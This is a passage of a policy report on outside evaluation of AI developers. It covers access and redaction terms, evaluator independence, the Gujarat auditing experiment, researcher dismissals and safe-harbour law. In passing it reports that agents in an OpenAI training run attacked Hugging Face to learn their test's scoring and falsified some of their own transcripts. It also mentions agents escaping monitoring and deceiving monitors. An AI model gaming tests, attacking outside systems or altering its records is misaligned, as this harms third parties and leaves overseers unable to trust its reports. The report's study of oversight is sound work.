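| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a planned test of monitoring | Samples of model versions, training records and monitoring records | OpenAI's standard practice of redacting confidential information |
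| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Pre-approved models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI's standard practice of redacting confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's government agreements mostly through examples. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the system fitted together before it found the vulnerabilities in the released product. Early access was useful even though the successful attack came later, because understanding a system helps testers decide where to look for weaknesses.

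A voluntary agreement may not give an institute everything it needs. For example, UK AISI couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

According to UA.News, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, since METR's staff have desks at Anthropic and can ask for records as questions arise. But unlike bank inspectors, whom banks can't refuse or choose, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

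SecureBio's position is much weaker, although Anthropic says it will consider giving the organization wider access and publication rights after the current review. Starting a new evaluator on a small job is reasonable, but readers should treat a first-tier review as something Anthropic has agreed to release.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has the most detailed published terms of the four. Apollo will assess four claims:

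- training did not reward models for undermining OpenAI's control over them;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, Apollo gets training data, records of changes to the training, and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. This information is suited to checking claims about training and internal use. But Mother Jones notes that OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. A developer could use one of these reasons to withhold almost any sensitive record.

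Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff is more restricted than METR's contact with Anthropic staff. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. An employee with a complaint may not want OpenAI to know they are talking to Apollo. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

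A separate rule covers what Apollo may publish from conversations. Suppose an engineer says that a team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo publishes facts that nobody wrote down, which are the facts interviews are best at uncovering.

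METR has more freedom at OpenAI but a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities, but only for one training run and within agreed limits on access and resources. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

Goodfire is harder to classify as an evaluator. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders.

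### What developers fear, and how they protect themselves

Developers worry most about trade secrets. Two people familiar with the October negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators inside the companies could take proprietary information to rivals. The most capable evaluators work with several developers, so one team may learn how two competitors train their models. The team could accidentally reveal a secret, for instance by asking one company why it doesn't use a method the team saw at another.

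Evaluators' own computers are another weak point. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and in the second, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, a developer would want to know about both incidents before sending METR confidential files.

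Evaluators may also learn how an agent escaped its monitoring. Publishing the details would help attackers, as publishing a jailbreak would, but leaving them out gives readers less to check.

METR's team has no access to customer data. A business that sent its contracts to Claude agreed to let Anthropic handle them, but did not agree to share them with METR. Without this data, evaluators can't see everything that goes wrong in real use, but the restriction is easier to justify than one that hides embarrassing results.

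Company laptops probably help prevent leaks, since sensitive files can stay on machines that the developer manages. Anthropic has also disguised the names of unreleased models. METR's November report calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, but METR understood that Anthropic's staff use other names, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If METR's notes leaked, the different names would make them harder to match with other leaked documents. This protection takes little effort and doesn't weaken the evaluation.

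Two measures that the negotiators discussed would have greater drawbacks. Under the first, the developer's employees would watch the embedded teams work. This might stop someone from copying files, but staff would speak less freely in front of a colleague. The second would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this rule covered whole organisations, each could serve only one developer at a time, which would make it harder to compare companies.

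METR already had staff at Anthropic when it signed with OpenAI in November, so the companies evidently did not impose such a ban on METR as a whole. A rule covering individual staff would be more sensible, because METR could then send different people to each company while applying the same methods at both.

### The October negotiations

In September Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as of 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. A week later Anthropic announced METR's terms.

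Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It confirmed that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, while they learned how its models work and the two sides got used to each other. This is consistent with the tiers that Anthropic later announced.

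OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions. But Reuters had seen a contract of the kind already in use, under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. If almost everything an evaluator sees inside the company counts as confidential, the power to redact nearly amounts to approval over the whole report.

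The two rights still have different effects. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews and find the company's safety case inadequate in four. A company with approval rights could block three of those four. The public would see seven reviews, of which one (14%) is critical, when the true share is 40%. If the company can only redact evidence, the public sees all four critical conclusions, though it may not be able to check the reasons for them.

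Reuters' sources also said that the facts that matter most for judging a model's risk are often trade secrets, a problem that better drafting can't remove. For instance, a new training method may be the reason a model is more capable and also the reason it has started to deceive its monitors. An evaluator who can't mention the method can report the deception but not its cause.

### Six days inside OpenAI

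The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how terms can change after evaluators arrive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the investigators worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days at its offices, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July.

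After that visit, they sent OpenAI a report that raised questions about how the company had put together the data it gave them. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, they said the data was still incomplete. They received a fuller set of transcripts on a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and published on 26 August.

The published report would have been weaker if the researchers had accepted the first dataset. They could ask for more because they could see that something was missing. That is hard for an evaluator who gets one batch of files and can't ask how the developer chose them. OpenAI also deserves some credit, since it could have refused the extra visits.

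The researchers eventually had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They concluded from these that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. Outsiders who saw only the damage could not have established this.

But even internal records can be unreliable. The agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and the researchers found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An evaluator therefore needs to know how a developer records its models' actions and whether a model could have changed the record.

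OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope also excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers answered seven agreed questions about what the agents had done. They could not say whether OpenAI had responded well, because that was not one of the questions.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures, such as transcript lengths. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.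 These redactions seem fairly mild, since readers can still learn from a marked paraphrase what the agents were reasoning about.

Pressure on the wording is harder to measure. The researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They said this concern had affected their judgement while drafting, editing and redacting, but they stood by their conclusions.

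The concern was reasonable. OpenAI was under no obligation to let them in, and a company that regretted granting access could keep the next incident to itself. Yet the same concern could lead any evaluator who hopes for another invitation to soften its reports. Readers can see where text has been redacted, but not where it has been softened. The admission helps because it lets readers allow for the softening, though they don't know by how much.

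### A report without most of its evidence

The main conclusion of METR's November report on Anthropic's pace of research was blunt, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. During the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff its forecasts for future models and figures on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview the employees responsible.

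With this access, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with an earlier estimate of about 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who could test only released models would have missed part of the acceleration.

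METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is one of the most useful things an evaluator with internal access can do, since the public couldn't have found the discrepancy with only one of the documents.

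For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report, describes these terms. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

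The missing evidence matters more for some conclusions than for others. METR published its estimate of 1.9 times with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so readers know how uncertain it is. It is harder for them to assess METR's view that no major bottleneck would stop further progress over the next 12 months, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz regretted. METR said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view. Other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

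METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it all together. It also said that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat published in full. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also said that METR had reached its conclusions with complete independence and that Anthropic was still weighing its decision.

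The safety argument is serious. If a training method had doubled Anthropic's speed, publishing it might have doubled other companies' speed too. But Anthropic would also have commercial reasons to hide such a method, especially just before selling shares to the public. Readers can't tell whether a given redaction protected the public or the company, and many probably did both.

Showing the redacted evidence to a second group of experts under the same duty of secrecy could reduce the problem. If they independently reached METR's conclusions, the public would have more reason to believe those conclusions, and competitors would learn nothing new. Disagreement would also be informative, since METR says the evidence is open to more than one interpretation.

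METR's embedded team at Anthropic works under the narrower redaction terms announced in October. Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. A training method doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so the first time METR wants to publish something about what makes Anthropic's research faster, the two may disagree about what counts as "architecture". METR will be able to disclose that disagreement publicly.

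### Which conditions exist and which are only proposals

Evaluators, researchers and developers have proposed conditions that go beyond current agreements. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter by the time of Reuters' October report. METR published its proposals the day before Anthropic announced its terms. METR had also called for deeper investigations of incidents, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

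| | Conditions that developers have accepted or imposed | Conditions that others have proposed, or that negotiators have discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts an investigation | The developer invites the evaluator | Independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents |
| Scope | The two sides agree on it, or the developer sets it | Broad access, including running the models involved and analysing their training data |
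| Staff contact | Open for METR at Anthropic; an approved list for Apollo at OpenAI | Private interviews and protection from retaliation |
| Publication | Ranges from approval by the developer to limited redactions | Full control by evaluators, and timely publication |
| Missing evidence | Some evaluators can disclose redactions, and some can dispute them | Disclosure of redactions and limits on access as a general rule |
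| Protection of secrets | Company laptops, off-limits categories and redaction | Observers from the company; a ban on working for two developers at once |

Some of the proposed conditions already apply at one company but not at others. METR can discuss sensitive matters with Anthropic's staff much as a colleague would, which is close to what the open letter asks for, but SecureBio can't publish without Anthropic's permission. It therefore makes little sense to say that a developer "allows independent evaluation" without naming the evaluator and the terms.

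Deep access has usually gone to evaluators the developer already knew. METR and Apollo, for example, had both tested unreleased models before they embedded staff. Companies are understandably more willing to show secrets to people who have kept their secrets before. As a result, a capable newcomer may wait years for the access it needs to do its best work.

Developers have allowed outside evaluators to publish some unfavourable conclusions. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports from February and August. It later updated its review of the February report and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines. Anthropic's terms have thus allowed criticism of its documents and forecasts. Neither company's embedded evaluators had yet had to report something that could stop a major release.

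## Can evaluators stay independent of the developers they test?

Evaluators depend on the developers whose problems they have to report, including problems serious enough to stop a release. The developer chooses the evaluator, may pay it, decides what it can see and can decline to invite it again. Each of these can make a report milder than it should be, even if everyone involved is honest.

Suppose five evaluators offer to estimate the chance that a visitor will get the quiz answer out of the museum's chatbot. Their honest estimates would be 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. The museum has read their earlier reports and hires the evaluator whose approach seems most reasonable, who is also the one who usually finds the least risk. Visitors then read that the risk is 5%, although the five estimates average 15%.

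Payment affects close calls, because an evaluator with salaries to pay may give a client the benefit of the doubt without noticing. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) also warn about other ties, such as owning shares in the developer or hoping for a job there. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

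Evaluators that take no money from developers still need access to their models. METR has acknowledged, NPR reported, that working with unreleased models and getting some computing power free "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Developers also control the timetable. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A team with so little time may miss problems and accurately report that it found few.

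Evaluators fear losing a client more when they have few. Suppose harsh wording adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a client won't come back. An auditor with 15 equally valuable clients expects to lose about 0.7% of its work by being harsh to one of them, while an evaluator with four expects to lose 2.5%. METR is roughly in that evaluator's position, since the METR *Progress Report* (2026) lists four developers that gave it access to their most capable internal models.

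METR's experience so far is fairly reassuring. The investigators had feared that a harsh report would deter developers, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR three months after the Hugging Face report came out. Anthropic also gave desks to METR's staff after METR had criticised Anthropic's risk reports. A developer would look very bad if it dropped a well-known evaluator after an unfavourable report, but a small, little-known evaluator doesn't have that protection.

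### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the businesses they audit. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the court that created this system barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to ban auditors that filed inaccurate reports.

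Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the audit system was largely corrupt anyway. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random and made four changes:

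- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
- they sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers' (52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter).

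The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, engineers also checked a sample of those plants, without having warned the auditors that checks were possible. They found that 29% of audits there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. With the four changes, false passes were 80% less common, at about 6% of audits.

The errors also shrank. Auditors in the old system understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Auditors in the new system reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, closing at least half of that gap.

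About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully on plants in the new system. The same firms behaved differently depending on who chose them, paid them and checked their work, so differences in character between firms don't explain the results.

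The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits, and an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random.

More frequent inspections alone achieved much less. In the same project, the researchers raised government inspections at some plants from about two a year to about four. An early analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) found that inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

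### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Paying evaluators from a central pool is the easiest part to copy, since a fund can do this even if there are only a few evaluators.

Random assignment is harder because AI evaluators specialise, whereas dozens of firms in Gujarat could do the same job. A lottery that sent SecureBio to study a training run, or METR to study viruses, would waste their expertise. A fund could still choose at random among the two or three teams qualified for a particular job, which would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. But the same teams would soon be assigned to that developer again, so they would still have some reason to stay on good terms with it.

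Repeat checks would work for some findings. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, and so should two teams that run the same attacks on the same model. But nobody knows the true chance that a company will lose control of its agents, so a fund couldn't pay evaluators for estimating it accurately. Paying them to agree with a second team might only encourage both teams to give the expected answer.

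The largest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off after a bad report. A developer that volunteers for evaluation faces no comparable penalty, so more truthful reports might change its behaviour less than a plant's.

### Who pays evaluators now

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and said it took none from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

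METR's money comes from donors. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group that pools large donations. In August 2026, METR said it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reported.

Donors can influence an evaluator too. An organisation funded by people who worry about AI might find it awkward to report that a model is safe, though that pressure would at least push in the opposite direction from a developer's money. Koivula and Tlaie object on more practical grounds that donations are too small and unpredictable to support a whole industry of evaluators.

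Evaluators can also struggle to hire even when they have money. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Both are still tiny compared with developers that have thousands of employees.

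Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they police. He thinks access may tempt these experts even more than pay. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason to avoid making enemies there, and rules about fees don't remove that reason.

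Accenture has closer commercial ties to a developer than METR does. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. That partnership promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, so a damaging report by Faculty could reduce sales in another part of Accenture. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict of interest.

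Anthropic defended the direct payment by saying that the work was urgent and that no settled system for funding evaluators existed. It said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Those are fair reasons for paying the fee now, but they don't address the joint business group, which would give Accenture the same interest in Anthropic's sales even if somebody else paid for the evaluation.

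### The evaluators' minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter sets out conditions that address most of these pressures. Evaluators should:

- control their own findings and what they publish;
- have broad access inside the companies;
- have protection from retaliation;
- have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

Accenture appears to fail the last condition, because Faculty and the people who sell Anthropic's tools report to the same parent company. Accenture could argue that the two groups work separately.

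METR meets that condition more easily, although its control over publication has varied. Anthropic could review and edit the public summary of METR's unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, so readers could take it into account.

Many of the letter's signatories work as evaluators or might want to, so they would benefit from better terms. But they would also lose work under a strict ban on other business, which makes that condition more convincing.

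### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's staff being willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and both said OpenAI had linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He said he got no details and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

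Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied doing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

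OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an internal investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what they had described in their public letter, that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had reported that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with one such organisation.

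Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers have an interest in being believed. A company that gives evaluators access does need to be able to punish leaks, or it will have little reason to give them access again.

But the effect on evaluators depends only partly on who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If employees don't know which conversations could get them dismissed, they will probably avoid useful ones too. OpenAI could reduce that fear by giving staff written rules on what they may tell evaluators, and by telling anyone it dismisses which rule they broke.

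Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but the company's November agreement with METR suggests that it did not.

### Comparing the remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that each leading company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Four such companies would therefore provide $40 million to $200 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators, who would have a protected way to report interference.

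One proposed model for evaluators is TÜV, the German inspection organisation. It began after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect boilers. This is a good precedent for competitors sharing the cost of inspections. But an exploding boiler ruins its owner's business, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on strangers, so developers have less reason to pay for strict inspectors.

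*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

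The levels would show how much an auditor had to take on trust, but not whether it wanted the company's business, so the proposal adds rules on independence. Auditors would disclose financial ties and work on standard terms, to keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

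| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The developer no longer pays the evaluator, or chooses it if the fund does | The developer still controls access |
| Random assignment | Leniency no longer wins work | Few teams are qualified for each job |
| Ban on other business | A bad report no longer costs the evaluator other sales | Fees and access still matter |
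| Published conflicts of interest | Readers can allow for possible bias | The evaluator's incentives stay the same |
| Waiting periods between jobs | An evaluator can't move straight to a developer | Hiring gets harder in a field short of staff |
| Assurance levels | Readers know how deep the audit went | A developer can still pick and pay the auditor |

Publishing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy, and it has already started. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about such conflicts. But a reader who learns that Accenture has a joint business with Anthropic still can't tell how much, if at all, the partnership softened a report.

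Gujarat's old system had time limits for auditors and threatened them with a ban, but these rules did not prevent false passes. This also suggests that rules for evaluators may not be enough while developers go on hiring them. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating evaluators too. In a field this small, rotation could do harm, because a developer might have to replace the team that understands its systems best with one that understands them less well.

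The closest match to what worked in Gujarat would be a pooled fund that picks among qualified teams, pays them a fixed fee and has a second team repeat some of their tests. The fund could start with the few evaluators that exist now. But the plants in the Gujarat experiment had to use the auditor they were assigned, while a developer could refuse access to the team the fund chose.

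## What can law add to voluntary testing?

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot. Doing so without the developer's permission usually breaks the terms of service, so the developer can close the account and perhaps sue. A law could protect these uninvited testers. It could also require developers to give outside evaluators access to their models.

### Testers nobody invited

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies. The terms of service for popular models forbade jailbreaking and much else that safety researchers do, and let companies close accounts without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. An artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem repeatedly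 lost his account without warning.

The threat of a ban also affects what people test. Based on informal discussions with colleagues, the researchers thought it pushed people towards milder attacks. It also made Meta's Llama 2 a popular target, because anyone could download the model and test it without an account that could be banned. A model with few published flaws may therefore be one that researchers were afraid to test. The discussions left out people who had been deterred from testing altogether, so they may understate the problem.

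Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical barrier that protects copyrighted work. It isn't clear how far either law covers messages typed to a chatbot. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT in its research.

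Criminal charges against good-faith security researchers became less likely in 2022, when the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and getting a model to write racist jokes may not count as "security research."

In 2024, the US government refused researchers an exemption from Section 1201 to study the trustworthiness of AI systems. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She was largely right about bans, since a copyright exemption would not make a company reopen an account. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that officials saw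 too little evidence that the law deterred anyone. Such evidence is hard to collect because there is no record of studies that researchers were too afraid to start.

Although the Copyright Office refused the exemption, it clarified that some techniques for testing AI don't violate Section 1201, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy explained. In June 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened a new round of requests for exemptions, giving researchers another chance to ask.

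### Safe harbours and shared reports

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises. The legal promise is not to sue, to treat the research as authorised and to waive any terms of service that forbid it. The technical promise is to avoid suspending researchers' accounts, and to offer a fair appeal if they are suspended. In return, researchers would leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

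A tester's protection depends heavily on who decides whether they acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves, so either could have withdrawn protection from someone whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues would not let the company decide alone. They also suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers, as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's social media data.

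Criminals might call themselves researchers to get the same protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This works well when a model produces insults, because the harm is small and the company can investigate afterwards. But if someone obtains instructions for a biological weapon, they still have them after the company closes their account, so approving testers in advance makes more sense. OpenAI does this in its private programme for biological jailbreaks, which now pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak.

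Testers also need somewhere to send their findings. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop that it wasn't clear whom to notify when a flaw affects both a model's developer and the companies that build products on the model, as Freedom to Tinker reported. The legal scholar Amit Elazari warned the same workshop that enthusiasm for red-teaming had grown faster than efforts to protect the people doing it, according to Appel.

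A later paper with 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, calls for a central system for reporting flaws. Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, says many researchers now report a flaw to nobody, or to only one of the developers it affects. That leaves the other developers exposed, since the same attack can work on many models. One attack template in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena worked on nine. But a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, so it would need strict limits on who could read it.

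Developers have improved their protections for outside researchers unevenly. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that none of the seven companies fully protected these researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere offered some protection beyond ordinary security research, though its scope was unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it protects testers only if the company whose model they test has adopted it.

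Two months later, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws. It covers prompt injections that work at least half the time and excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI reserves for private programmes. An injection that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, although an attacker could send it to thousands of people. A bounty is also narrower than a safe harbour, because it doesn't protect people who look for flaws outside its scope.

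Klyman and colleagues think legislators should require safe harbours if companies won't adopt them. The Federation of American Scientists has urged Congress to write one into law. A safe harbour law would be among the cheapest ways to improve testing, since it would lead to more public testing without anyone having to fund or license an evaluator.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them by attacking them, but it doesn't say that outsiders must do it. Outside testing is covered by a code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators assess a new model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could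 become important because so few evaluators are available.

Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules. This is close to a safe harbour, but it covers only evaluators whom the developer has accepted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

American states began by requiring disclosure. California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, makes large developers report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer can comply by reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach, but Illinois SB 315 goes further by providing for annual independent audits.

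| Measure | What it asks for | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluation of new models, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | A report on how far outsiders took part | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure, much as in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |
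| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Audits by licensed organisations | Introduced July 2026 |
| White House accord | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Signed September 2026; voluntary |

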